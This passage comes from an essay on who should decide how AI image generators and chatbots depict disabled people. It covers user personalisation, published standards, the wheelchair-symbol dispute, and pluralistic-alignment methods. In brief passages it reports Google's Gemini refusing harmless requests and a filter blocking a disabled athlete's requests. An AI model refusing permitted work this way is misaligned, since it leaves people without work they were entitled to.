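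The user has a say over the generic picture only because they asked for it, and most users are not disabled. One interviewee thought it unrealistic for a disabled person to work at a computer without help. After 30 comparisons, a personalised reward model might learn to show him disabled people who need help. The model would be judged to work perfectly, because the test is whether he likes the pictures. Mack and colleagues note that their participants' wishes often contradicted what disabled people had asked for in earlier research.

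Barreto's argument about the 51% and the 49% also counts only the satisfaction of the person who asks. That is fair when someone asks for a recipe or a private joke. But if a teacher puts a picture of a disabled pupil on a school flyer, hundreds of people may see it, and some may then treat the school's disabled pupils differently. Those pupils had no say in the teacher's 30 comparisons.

A defender of user choice can reply that this was already true of flyers before AI, when schools chose the photographs, and that a parent who dislikes the flyer can complain to the school, which is a better target than a software company. Personal choice may also produce more variety than a single default. If 70% of users prefer a wheelchair and 30% prefer something else, a default set by majority shows a wheelchair every time, whereas personalisation shows one 70% of the time.

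This is a good argument against letting a developer impose one picture on everybody. It is a weaker argument for leaving the matter to users, because the 70% reflects what users believe about disabled people. If most users share a stereotype, their separate choices will reproduce it, even though nobody decided that it should be so common.

Individual choice also needs a default. A new user hasn't ranked anything, so the model has to start with someone else's weights, most likely an average of earlier users'. Many people won't bother to change what they get. One participant in the experiment wrote that "the wheel chair was all I needed to make my decision". Mack and colleagues recommend that developers either ask users for more detail or choose widely accepted defaults, such as a neutral or positive expression unless the user requests something else. The woman with PTSD could still ask for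 an angry face, but the developer would choose the expression for everyone who didn't ask.

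## The view that developers or public bodies should set a common standard

Somebody has to choose the expression for users who don't ask for one. Some people think the developer should publish one standard for everybody, or that a public body should set one for developers to follow. In Coyne's terms this is the extension model, so the remedy for disagreement among annotators is a clearer rule.

### The case for one standard

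A publisher who needs 200 illustrations for a textbook wants the system to depict disabled people consistently throughout. A common standard also makes it possible to test a system. Lichtenberg and colleagues could count how often 17 models drew wheelchairs, but nobody can judge whether a model failed without a standard for what it should draw.

A common standard also makes it clear who is responsible. When an image generator kept giving Jess Smith a second forearm, only the company that made it could fix the problem. A company that publishes its own standard can't tell someone like Smith that it left the decision to a community lead, a vote or its users.

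Some requirements apply however disagreements about emphasis and identity are resolved. Blind people who disagree about whether a white cane should be shown close up or in the background can agree that it should be held in the hand. Developers don't need a theory of disability to know that hearing aids should be depicted accurately.

Developers already set standards, often without publishing them. OpenAI chose which images to remove before it trained DALL·E 2, and for InstructGPT it preferred annotators who agreed with its researchers. If a company is going to have a standard anyway, disabled people are better off when they can read it and object to it.

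### The wheelchair symbol

The blue and white wheelchair sign is an example of how officials have handled a similar disagreement. In 1968 the organisation now called Rehabilitation International held a contest for a sign to mark accessible places. Susanne Koefoed, a Danish design student, won with a headless stick figure in a wheelchair, and the organisers added a head. The United Nations and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) later endorsed the result, the International Symbol of Access.

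In 2011 the artist Sara Hendren and the philosopher Brian Glenney began putting transparent stickers on parking signs around Boston, laying a new figure over the old one. Hendren (2016) explains in *An Icon is a Verb* that they wanted to provoke questions about disability rather than supply a better sign. But people asked for a replacement, so a professional designer, Tim Ferguson Sauder, helped them make one. In their Accessible Icon, the head leans forward, the arm reaches back, and cuts in the wheel suggest motion.

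New York State adopted the new design in July 2014. The current version of the law, New York State's *Accessibility, Rules and Regulations* (2025), removes the word "handicapped" from signs. It also replaces the old figure with "a dynamic character leaning forward with a sense of movement", but only on new and replacement signs. According to the New York State Senate's *Governor Cuomo signs legislation*, the governor said the change would eliminate a stigma for more than a million New Yorkers.

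In May 2015 the Federal Highway Administration ruled against using the new design on traffic signs. Barry Gray, who chaired ISO's committee on graphical symbols, praised its dynamism but told Ober, in *Icon For Access*, that people might confuse it with symbols for wheelchair racing. The U.S. Access Board's *Guidance on the International Symbol of Accessibility*, issued in 2017, states that where federal standards call for the original symbol, it must appear even if state law specifies another. The main exception is for an alternative that works at least as well, which a business would have to prove if sued. A New York shop owner who follows state law could therefore still have to defend the sign in a federal lawsuit.

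### What disabled people said about it

Cathy Ludlum, a disability rights activist who controls her motorised wheelchair with three fingers, thought the new figure tied independence to the body. "Independence is who you are inside," she told Haigh (2015), in *Peppier handicapped symbol gets support, but problems remain*. Hendren replied that the symbol was meant to represent exactly this, and has said elsewhere that the arm stands for a person deciding where to go. The New York Department of State's *Accessibility Graphic and Components* reprints the designers' explanation that the arm suggests mobility whether or not the person uses her arms, but drivers looking at a parking sign don't get that explanation.

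In *The Great Blue Man Debate*, Tusler makes a social-model argument for the less flattering picture. He argues that the symbol marks an accessible place, which may matter to someone with a bad hip or a heavy suitcase as well as to a wheelchair user, and was never a portrait. "I never thought it looked like me," he writes. He says people with very different disabilities won ramps and kerb cuts by jointly demanding changes to their surroundings, and that an athletic figure turns attention back to the individual.

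In the essay printed beside Tusler's, Finn Bullers argues that people see the old figure several times a day and that it reinforces stereotypes of dependence and helplessness. Brendon Hildreth, who has cerebral palsy and hearing loss and speaks through a communication device, painted the new symbol at several businesses in his North Carolina town. He told Ober it shows that disabled people can be active and participate. Elizabeth Guffey, a disabled historian of design, cared more about the symbol's misuse than its appearance, because some countries have a reputation for putting it on places that aren't accessible.

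There seems to have been no reliable count of how many disabled people held each view. Bullers believed most disabled Americans supported the new symbol, but acknowledged he had no scientific poll. A year after the law passed, its sponsor, Carlucci (2015), announced signs "approved by disability advocates worldwide", although only some advocates had approved them. Bullers also asked whether nondisabled officials have the moral standing to decide how the public sees a disabled minority. He was criticising officials who kept the old symbol, but the question applies equally to those who imposed the new one.

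### An attempt to replace the wheelchair

Masterson reports in *Iconic accessibility symbol looks set to change* that strangers often challenge people with invisible disabilities who use accessible facilities. Neither design helps with this complaint, because both show a wheelchair. In 2022 Rehabilitation International and the International Union of Architects (UIA) held a contest for a more inclusive symbol.

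The UIA's *Jury Report* (2022) describes how the jury chose among 355 entries. The winner, an abstract shape called the "open door", was not among the top scorers in the first round and reached the final selection because one juror, Anna Crider, argued for it. In the last round each juror ranked six designs, and the open door won with the lowest total, 10 points to the runner-up's 12. Another juror, Mikhail Terentiev, stated for the record that the symbol should show "a person in a wheelchair, active and looking to the future", which is close to what Hendren's team had drawn. The jurors were reportedly all content with the result, but a slightly different jury could easily have chosen another symbol.

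The organisers proposed the open door to ISO. ISO's *Symboles graphiques* (2026), an amendment to the relevant standard, added signs for hand sanitiser and rideshare pickup. The final draft of a second amendment adds one for sign-language services, but neither amendment includes the open door. A standard that people everywhere rely on is slow to replace, even when the body that launched it wants a change.

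The best argument for a single symbol is that it helps people find facilities such as toilets. The U.S. Access Board points out that uniform symbols are easier to read, especially for people with low vision or cognitive disabilities, and Hendren also accepts the value of a standard sign. But people don't use AI pictures to find facilities, and a hundred near-identical pictures of disabled people are a fault, so the argument supports consistent rules for image generators but not consistent pictures.

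### What AI developers have published

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) says that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. Its *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that if OpenAI's models chose which instructions to obey by their own view of what is good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". OpenAI wants them to follow a chain of command instead, made up of its published rules and then instructions from OpenAI, developers and users.

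That works when somebody has given an instruction, but "a photo of a disabled person" contains none about wheelchairs. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI also retired much of its detailed style guidance, because more capable models need judgement in cases that instructions don't cover. None of the five values settles whether to draw the wheelchair. The model's judgement will come largely from its training, including other people's preference labels, so a general standard can do little to change who decides.

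OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide about the rules in its Model Spec, found that they largely agreed with them, and changed some of the points on which they didn't. If about 15% of respondents were disabled, the share of the world's population that the UIA jury cited, the survey would have included roughly 150 people with many different disabilities. A survey of that size can test general principles but is too small to show what people with dwarfism want.

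Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which covers the company's general-access models, mostly gives reasons for good behaviour and keeps firm rules for a few high-stakes cases. On contested questions, Anthropic wants Claude to offer balanced information and prefer neutral words to loaded ones. This advice is sensible for an argument about taxes, but it is harder to follow when a chatbot must choose between "autistic person" and "person with autism", because each term seems loaded to some readers.

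A company's reasons for having a standard may also differ from disabled people's reasons for wanting one. An earlier edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals. That is a normal goal for a company, but the safest picture for its reputation may be a bland one, or no picture at all, which is what Andreas Onea got when a filter blocked his requests.

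### Google's suspension of Gemini's pictures of people

In February 2024, users of Google's Gemini chatbot shared pictures it had made of German soldiers in 1943 and America's founding fathers as people of various races. Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice-president, gave two explanations in a blog post, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the system to show a range of people, so that a request for football players wouldn't produce only one ethnicity, but it had not allowed for prompts where showing a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests.

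A standard for depicting disability could fail in the same ways. A rule that every group of disabled people must include a mix of disabilities would suit an office scene but make a picture of a wheelchair basketball team inaccurate. A rule against showing disabled people as unhappy would produce a false picture of the residential institutions that British activists campaigned about. Onea has already encountered this kind of excessive caution.

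The episode gives some support to the argument about responsibility, because people knew which company to blame, and it stopped the feature and explained itself within days. In August 2024 it announced that some paying users would again be able to make pictures of people. But the errors were obviously absurd, and a less obvious one, such as a default that puts every disabled person in a wheelchair, is much less likely to cause a public outcry.

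### How style guides handle names

Editors have long had to set rules for disputed terms, and some of their guides no longer require one choice. The American Psychological Association's style guide accepts both person-first and identity-first language and lets writers mix them, but says they should use the form a group clearly prefers if they know of one. The National Center on Disability and Journalism at Arizona State University used to recommend person-first language by default. It dropped that advice after many disabled people objected, and it encourages journalists to ask the people they write about which terms they prefer.

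These guides still rule out some terms. The APA advises against "wheelchair-bound" (it suggests "wheelchair user") and against condescending euphemisms such as "special needs". So writers get a short list of words to avoid and a procedure for choosing among the rest.

The procedure works well for a reporter who can call the person in the story, but an image generator can't ask an imaginary person how they want to look. When a group has no clear preference, the APA leaves the choice to the writer, who may know very little about the group.

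### A minimum requirement or an ideal?

A standard can set a minimum, which rules out some depictions and allows the rest, or an ideal, which selects one kind as the best. New York's law does both by banning a word and prescribing a figure. Ludlum, Tusler and the standards bodies all objected to the figure.

Suppose a developer has ten pictures of a disabled person and the group is split into two camps. One camp accepts pictures 1 to 6, the other accepts 4 to 8, and both reject 9 and 10, perhaps because the bodies are malformed. A minimum requirement that excludes 9 and 10 removes nothing either camp accepts, but it leaves in 1 to 3, which the second camp dislikes, and 7 and 8, which the first camp dislikes. If the developer instead declares picture 2 the ideal, the second camp always gets a picture it rejects. Picture 5 would be a tolerable compromise, although it may be nobody's favourite.

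Minimum requirements also make it easier to satisfy several authorities. A company that sells an image generator worldwide can usually obey two countries' lists of forbidden depictions at once. If each country prescribed a different default picture, the company would need a separate version for each.

Developers would have to build a minimum requirement differently from an ordinary reward model. Tuning pushes the image model towards the highest scores, which makes the top-scoring kind of picture an ideal even if nobody intended it. A minimum needs a pass mark, like the one Microsoft's team set when it tested the Community Scorers as filters. If the software then always delivers the highest-scoring picture among those that pass, that kind of picture becomes the ideal again.

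A minimum standard such as "accurate and not demeaning" is also harder to agree on than it sounds. The lead of the US dwarfism organisation felt validated by pictures of strangers staring, which a cautious company might well class as demeaning. For invisible disabilities, a rule that the disability must be recognisable, like the one Microsoft's researchers applied, would enforce one side's view of how much to emphasise disability. A developer therefore needs members of the group to say what the standard should include, as two disability organisations did when they checked Xu and colleagues' guidelines. It also needs people to apply the standard, and raters trained in a company's policy may miss things that members would notice.

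A minimum standard for single pictures can't fix a bad default. If a model shows a wheelchair user every time it is asked for "a disabled person", each picture could still be accurate and respectful, and so pass. The developer could add a requirement for whole sets of pictures, for example that some of the people shown must not be in wheelchairs. Few people would object to that, but they would disagree about whether wheelchairs should appear in 60% of the pictures or 20%. A developer who sets that number is choosing an ideal rather than a minimum.

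## The view that AI systems should preserve the disagreement

A developer could base how often wheelchairs appear on disabled people's stated preferences, rather than choosing the frequency itself. If 60% of them prefer pictures with a visible assistive device and 40% prefer pictures without one, six in ten pictures could show a device. Supporters of pluralistic alignment want systems to work roughly this way, so that a minority's view still appears in the output.

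### Why picking a side misreports the group

Both camps in the dispute over visibility seem to have good reasons. One wants viewers to recognise disabled people in the media, and the other doesn't want a device to be all that viewers notice. If a company takes a vote among disabled people, then always shows a device and says this is how they want to appear, it is wrong about four in ten of them.

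Ordinary tuning tends to produce this result even if the reward model learns the votes perfectly. Tuning favours the top-scoring kind of picture, so if 60% of the votes favour showing devices, the generator draws them nearly every time. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) calls this amplification of the majority's view "preference collapse".

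In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) found signs of the same thing in chatbots. They compared people's answers to survey questions with those of language models before and after tuning. For Google's Gemma model, the distance from Americans' answers rose from 0.36 to 0.52, on a measure where 0 means the two sets of answers have the same distribution. Nearly all the models tested moved in that direction. These are old models, and the team calls its evidence initial.

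Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, argue that preserving legitimate disagreement is a *Selbstzweck*, an end in itself, and not only a way to make systems perform better. They distinguish such disagreement from mistakes, such as misreading the instructions or clicking the wrong button. Their argument therefore doesn't apply to every minority opinion. If one annotator in ten fails to notice that a white cane is in someone's armpit, the developer has no reason to put the cane there in a tenth of the pictures.

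### Three ways to preserve it

Sorensen and colleagues define three forms of pluralism. They wrote mainly about language models but think that the definitions also apply to images.

Overton pluralism means presenting the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable. An answer counts as reasonable if some evidence supports it or a significant share of people agree with it, and the developer may add further limits, for example for safety. For "a photo of a disabled person", the system could return ten images, four of them without a visible device. One image without a device would be enough to cover both views, but including four also shows the user roughly how common each view is. This helps to avoid false balance, where a fringe opinion looks as popular as a common one.

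Chatbots can preserve disagreement in one long answer, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to do so directly. Much less work addresses the views within one group. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, surveyed 70 works and found none that met their criteria for testing whether a system covers the range of views within a subgroup.

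In steerable pluralism, the system follows whichever view the user specifies. An image generator might have a setting for whether to show a device, or a list of organisations whose standards the user can choose. Microsoft's Community Scorers could supply such a list, but it would preserve only the differences between communities, not those within one. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) also counts personalisation as steerable pluralism, so this form overlaps with the view that users should decide and needs a default for the same reason. A setting labelled "as blind people prefer" would also hide the disagreements among blind people. Sorensen and colleagues warn that such broad labels can reduce a group to a stereotype.

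Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a chosen population would give it. Each request might produce one picture with a 60% chance of showing a device, so about 600 of a thousand pictures would show one. This form of pluralism comes closest to reporting the group's opinion accurately, but only across many pictures. If a user asked for four pictures and the system generated each one independently, there would be about a 16% chance that either all four or none of them showed a device.

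### Choosing whose judgements count

Developers have several ways to get from people's votes to outputs like these, and the methods do quite different things with a 60/40 split.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the developer choose whose predicted judgements count. The method starts with a dataset that records who gave each label. Software learns to predict how each annotator would judge something new, based on that person's earlier labels and characteristics such as age and gender. The developer then assigns the seats on an imaginary jury, for example four to blind people, four to wheelchair users and four to people with chronic pain. The software fills the seats with randomly chosen annotators who fit each description, predicts their votes and takes the majority. It repeats this with 100 different juries and returns the median verdict.

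If the developer assigns the seats in proportion to the population, and the jury compares a picture that shows a device with one that doesn't, about seven of the twelve jurors will favour the device on average. Some juries will go the other way by chance, but the median verdict will favour the device, as in an ordinary majority vote. If the developer gives most of the seats to people with invisible disabilities, the verdict may flip. In both cases the system delivers a single verdict and shows the dissenting votes only to the developer, so jury learning doesn't preserve the disagreement in the pictures.

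It does make the choice of judges explicit, and that choice affects which comments are judged toxic. Gordon and colleagues tested the method on 107,620 social media comments that 17,280 annotators had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. Its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that predicts the same rating for everyone. The team then asked online moderators to compose juries. Across the 16 juries the team could analyse, about 14% of decisions on whether a comment was toxic changed, and the changes were concentrated among comments that had divided the annotators. The dataset records whether annotators are disabled, but the moderators could choose jurors only by gender, race and political affiliation.

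### Raising the worst-off group's score

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies the egalitarian rule that a society should make its worst-off members as well off as possible. The software sorts annotators into groups with similar preferences, each with its own reward model. It assigns every annotator to the group whose model best predicts their choices, retrains the models on the new groups' labels, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. The developer has to set the number of groups beforehand. During tuning, the software repeatedly finds the group whose reward model gives the current outputs the lowest average score, then adjusts the generator to raise that score. A penalty keeps the generator from straying too far from its original behaviour.

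For example, suppose one camp in a divided group scores pictures with a device as 1 and all others as 0, while the other camp does the reverse. If a share *q* of the pictures show a device, the first camp's average score is *q* and the second's is 1 − *q*. Ignoring the penalty, the lower of these scores is highest when *q* is one half, so the generator should show a device in half of its pictures. The calculation doesn't use the sizes of the camps, so a 60/40 split and a 90/10 split give the same result.

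The result changes again if the generator can draw a compromise, such as a person whose folded cane is just visible on a table. If both camps score that picture 0.7, the best policy is to draw it every time, because an even mix gives each camp only 0.5. Both camps then get a tolerable picture, but the output doesn't show that they disagreed.

The method also assumes that the camps' scores are comparable. Sorensen and colleagues caution that people may not report their values on the same scale. A group that scores everything low would then look worse off than it is.

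Chakraborty and colleagues tested MaxMin-RLHF on text, using GPT-4 to simulate annotators from two groups with different preferences. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, an ordinary reward model correctly predicted 72% of the majority's choices but only 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing. By the minority's standards, a chatbot tuned on that model beat the untuned version in 45% of comparisons. One tuned with MaxMin-RLHF beat it in 60%, and the majority did no worse. These results are encouraging, but the test used only 50 prompts. The software had also learned to tell the groups apart using evenly divided data, so the results don't show that it could find a small minority by itself.

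### Matching the split

Halpern and colleagues train several reward models instead of one. They aim for pairwise calibration, which means that for every pair of outputs, the share of reward models that score the first higher should equal the share of annotators who prefer it. They measure the error by averaging the squared gap between the two shares over many pairs.

With a 60/40 split, a single reward model has to favour one picture outright. If it favours the device, the device's share is 100% instead of 60%, and the error is 0.4², or 0.16. Five equally weighted reward models have no error on this pair if three of them favour the device. Two models are also enough if the one that favours the device has a weight of 0.6 and the other 0.4.

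The software builds the set one model at a time. It trains the first on the annotators' vote shares, finds where the prediction is still wrong, and trains the next model to correct those errors. Then it adjusts the weights and repeats. It needs several people's votes on each pair, but no record of who cast which vote or what groups the voters belong to. On four datasets of text comparisons, two to four reward models were enough to beat the best result any single model could achieve, and the gains tapered off at around six.

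The developer then tunes a separate generator for each reward model. The developer can use these generators for any of Sorensen's three forms: the system can show one picture from each generator, let the user pick a generator, or choose one at random according to its weight. Halpern and colleagues think random choice is especially valuable for creative work such as image generation. In our example, random choice would show a device 60% of the time.

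The methods differ most when the minority is small. This table applies when a jury's seats are in proportion to the population, no compromise picture is available, and the calibrated system chooses its generator at random.

| Method | Pictures with a device, 60/40 split | Pictures with a device, 90/10 split |
|---|---|---|
| Jury learning | 100% | 100% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 50% | 50% |
| Pairwise calibrated rewards | 60% | 90% |

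If the reason for preserving disagreement is to report the group accurately, only the method in the last row does that. MaxMin-RLHF makes a minority of one in ten look like half the group. Its defenders can answer that the aim is fairness, and that a small minority that already gets little attention shouldn't also get few pictures. This is reasonable, but it relies on a claim about what minorities deserve, which a developer would have to defend separately.

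Even with pairwise calibration, many different sets of reward models fit the same vote shares, so a developer can't call any one model the view of deaf people. Vote shares on pairs also don't show which picture people would choose from a larger set. For example, annotators might compare a close-up of a wheelchair user, a picture with the wheelchair in the background, and one with no wheelchair. If half rank them in that order and half in the reverse order, every pair splits 50/50 and nobody likes the second picture best. If all six possible rankings were equally common, every pair would still split 50/50, but a third of annotators would like the second picture best. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that a developer would have to collect rankings or choices from larger sets to tell such cases apart.

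### People can only choose between the options they see

All three methods start from people's judgements of particular outputs, and a choice between two outputs reveals little if they are nearly the same. A person who wants no device shown can't express that preference when both pictures include a wheelchair. This would have been a serious problem with the image models in Tevissen's early audit, where at least 94% of pictures showed a wheelchair. At that rate, only about one randomly chosen pair in nine would have one picture with a wheelchair and one without.

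*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) measured the same problem in chatbots, surveying 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each everyday prompt, participants chose among responses that the researchers had selected to express different values. For example, some people who write "I'm struggling with a loss" want comfort that draws on their faith, while others want a secular reply. Preferences varied widely within every country. But when the researchers gave 21 leading language models the same prompts in English, the models' answers matched only 41% of people's preferences. Nearly all the answers were secular and focused on individual self-expression.

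Developers usually generate options by running a model several times on the same prompt. When Zhang and colleagues did this, only 15% of the sets of four responses included at least one that reflected traditional values. Asking one model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. The technique is called negatively correlated sampling, because including one type of response makes another of the same type less likely.

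The change had a large effect on what models could learn. The researchers had an AI judge choose the response in each set that best fitted a given value, then tuned models on those choices. Models tuned on ordinary options expressed the value better than the originals in only about half of comparisons, the rate expected by chance, while models tuned on deliberately varied options did so in roughly 70–90%. One model asked for variety also produced more useful options than 21 models sampled in the ordinary way, so a developer can't solve the problem just by adding more models.

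The team used varied options to build the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 shared prompts, which provides the vote shares that pairwise calibration requires. Annotators also explained 44% of their choices. The dataset's balanced samples account for age, gender and ethnicity but not disability. Community Alignment covers text. For images, *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) introduces DIVE, a dataset for pluralistic alignment.

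Asking for variety helps only with differences that a person or model identifies. A developer might vary the device, mood and setting but never offer a picture of a blind farmer, a subject that even the Kenyan organisation overlooked at first.

### A single picture can't show a range

Someone who needs one picture for a poster can't use a set of ten, and a picture chosen at random shows only one side of the dispute. Sorensen and colleagues accept that Overton pluralism needs answers long enough to include several views, and that randomness is a drawback where a system's behaviour must be tightly controlled. A designer who gets a picture with a wheelchair on Monday and one with no sign of disability on Tuesday may think the software is unreliable.

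Defenders can reply that most people see many pictures. The textbook publisher who needs 200 illustrations would get about 120 with a device, and usually between about 106 and 134. For the poster, the system could add a note that disabled people disagree about showing devices. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) similarly recommends that chatbots mark a view as one among several reasonable ones. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* compares this to a court that issues one binding ruling but publishes the dissenting opinions. The comparison fits the designer, who can read the note and change the picture, better than it fits people who pass the poster in the street, because the note won't be on it.

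A set that includes everyone's view may also please fewer people than its supporters expect. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) points out that adding one group's perspective to a chatbot's answer can reduce another group's approval of it. Some disabled people would presumably object to a set of pictures because four of them showed no device, even though the other six were what they wanted.

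### Proportions can become a quota

A rule that 60% of pictures must show a device looks like a quota, and it could fail in the same way as Gemini's pictures of German soldiers. Supporters can reasonably answer this version of the objection because Sorensen and colleagues define the proportions separately for each prompt, so the share of wheelchairs in pictures of a wheelchair basketball team should be close to 100%. The existing defaults also amount to a quota, sometimes of nearly 100%, and no disabled person voted for them.

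The 60% is the share of people who prefer a certain picture, not the share of disabled people who use a device. A viewer who treats the pictures as a sample of disabled people could therefore be misled even if the system matches those preferences exactly.

A person's favourite picture also isn't the same as the mix they would like. Suppose every disabled person wants about seven pictures in ten to show a device. If asked to choose between a picture with a device and one without, they might all choose the one with the device. A perfectly calibrated system would then show a device every time, which none of them wanted. A developer could avoid this by asking people to compare whole sets of pictures, but would have to collect new labels.

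Overall proportions can also hide errors. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one group and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences still chooses A half the time, which matches the whole population. The first group might be blind people, who mostly want canes shown, and the second people with chronic pain, who mostly want no device. The model would then leave canes out of most pictures of blind people and add devices to most pictures of people with chronic pain. A developer can catch this only by checking each group separately, and small groups may have too few annotators for a reliable figure.

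### Somebody still has to set the limits

Proportional output reproduces bad opinions along with good ones. If 30% of annotators like pictures that invite pity, a system that matches them will produce those pictures 30% of the time. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest first excluding unreasonable answers, either by requiring a minimum level of support or by having someone impose limits.

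Neither way of excluding them avoids the question of who decides. In *Back to the Communities* (2025), people evaluated AI-generated pictures of their own countries. A 40-year-old woman found a picture of "a person in Nigeria" demeaning and was dissatisfied with it, while a man the same age did not find it demeaning and was strongly satisfied. She would have a veto if one objection were enough to remove a picture, but she might be outvoted if removal required many.

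Halpern and colleagues offer a partial remedy. They prove that a developer can remove reward models that disagree with the population far more than necessary while losing only a little accuracy. This would exclude a few annotators with bizarre preferences. But how rare a view is doesn't determine whether it is demeaning. The remedy might remove a reward model that reflected an unusual but reasonable minority, and it would not filter out a stereotype that most annotators shared.

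A supporter of this view can fairly reply that the limit need only be a minimum standard, and that the system can preserve disagreement over everything that meets it. But an organisation, a vote, the users or a developer would still have to set that minimum, so preserving disagreement can't entirely replace the other four views.

Someone also has to decide whose disagreement to preserve. Jury learning needs categories of people, and the developer who assigns the jury seats can influence the verdict. Gordon and colleagues warn that a company might use the jury to evade blame for its decisions. MaxMin-RLHF requires the developer to choose the number of groups, and if the developer chooses two, deafblind people's views will probably be lost within one of them. Pairwise calibration needs neither categories nor a set number of groups, but it matches the preferences of whoever voted. If the voters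 are visitors to a website such as Arena, even a perfectly calibrated system will preserve only their disagreements.

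## Whether the choice of annotators changes the answer

In an invented example, 70% of wheelchair users want "a photo of a disabled person" to show an assistive device, but only 35% of people with invisible disabilities do. If one developer's annotator pool is 80% wheelchair users and 20% people with invisible disabilities, 63% of the votes favour showing the device (0.8 × 70 plus 0.2 × 35). If another developer's pool is 30% wheelchair users and 70% people with invisible disabilities, the figure is 45.5%, so most votes are against it. The majority changes when wheelchair users make up about 43% of the pool. Opinions within each group are the same in both cases, and both developers could truthfully say that they asked disabled people.

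A generator tuned in the ordinary way on the first pool's votes would then nearly always show a device, and one tuned on the second pool's votes would hardly ever show one. Even a pairwise-calibrated system would only reproduce the split in the pool it learned from. Using a thousand annotators instead of a hundred would make the 63% more precise, but the figure would still describe only that mix of people.

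The mix of annotators matters less when the majority in each subgroup prefers the same thing. If 70% of one subgroup and 55% of the other want the device, it wins in any mix of the two, and only the margin changes. So a developer needs to know how much real subgroups differ, and on which questions.

### Autistic adults in two countries

The best evidence comes from surveys about what people want to be called. Taboas, Doepke and Zimmerman, in *Preferences for identity-first versus person-first language in a US sample*, surveyed 299 autistic adults, of whom 87% preferred identity-first language for themselves. Buijsman, Begeer and Scheeren (2022), in *‘Autistic person’ or ‘person with autism’?*, asked 1,026 autistic adults in the Netherlands to choose one term. A person-first term was chosen by 68.3% and an identity-first one by 22.7%. A developer would have a chatbot write "autistic person"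 based on the first survey and "person with autism" based on the second.

If the developer merged the two sets of answers, person-first language would win by 56% to 37%, simply because the Dutch survey was larger.

Buijsman and colleagues had expected their respondents to prefer identity-first language, and they discuss possible reasons why they didn't. Word order can't explain it, because adjectives come before the noun in Dutch, as they do in English. Dutch speakers sometimes use the noun "autist" as an insult, but English speakers do the same with some identity-first terms. The team also suggests that Dutch culture values modesty and conformity, which might discourage people from embracing a distinctive identity. This is speculative, since the survey didn't measure conformity.

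Recruitment is another possible explanation. The Dutch respondents belonged to the Netherlands Autism Register, which emails its members a questionnaire every year. Many had joined years earlier, and none had signed up to answer questions about terminology. Earlier British and Australian surveys, which favoured identity-first terms, had recruited partly through social media and online forums, where activists may be more common. But the register's website used person-first language almost exclusively until 2020, which may have put off people who disliked it. The survey question was also phrased in person-first language, asking which label respondents preferred "when it comes to people with autism".

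### Language or recruitment?

A second Dutch survey helps to separate these explanations. Bosman and Thijs (2023), in *Language Preferences in the Dutch Autism Community*, recruited 215 autistic adults through Bosman's contacts and disability-advocacy networks, and asked them to pass the survey on. These adults also rated person-first language higher when somebody was speaking to them, at 4.49 out of 7 against 4.00 for identity-first language. If recruitment from the register had caused the earlier result, this group should have rated identity-first language higher.

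The comparison isn't perfect, because the person-first example in this survey was "you have autism", which people may like better than "person with autism", as English speakers apparently do. Keating, Hickman and colleagues (2022), in *Autism‐related language preferences of English‐speaking individuals across the globe*, asked 654 autistic adults to tick every term they would be happy to use. About 39% ticked "has autism" and only 24% ticked "person with autism", counting close variants of each. The most popular term for a person was "autistic person", at 79.5%.

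Keating and colleagues also found no significant difference between six English-speaking countries in the terms people would use for an autistic person. *Preferences for Identity-First and Person-First Language* (Schuck, Chetcuti and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 studies with 6,350 participants. Fourteen measured which term people preferred, and in ten of these more people chose identity-first language. Two studies, both in Dutch, found a preference for person-first over identity-first language.

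Dutch language or culture therefore probably explains much of the gap, although recruitment may have widened it. This makes labels collected in English a poor guide for developers deciding what a chatbot should write in Dutch. Pooling annotators across languages can also produce a single winner that is wrong for some of those languages.

### Who answers a survey about autism

The choice of annotators also matters within one language, because people's preferences vary with how they relate to their autism. Bosman and Thijs found that respondents who felt more connected to the autism community liked identity-first language more, with a correlation of 0.42, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. *Understanding language preference* (2022) reports a similar pattern for people with a stronger autism identity. In the same study, people who had experienced and internalised more stigma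 tended to like identity-first terms less and find them more offensive.

A developer who recruits through advocacy groups will probably meet more people of the first kind. For *Social media shaping autism perception and identity*, Skafle, Gabarron and Nordahl-Hansen (2024) interviewed 12 autistic adults in Norway. Many had found role models or useful advice online, but some discussions were aggressive and left participants feeling alienated. Someone who leaves an online group for that reason won't see a survey advertised there, so the remaining members will seem more united than autistic people in general.

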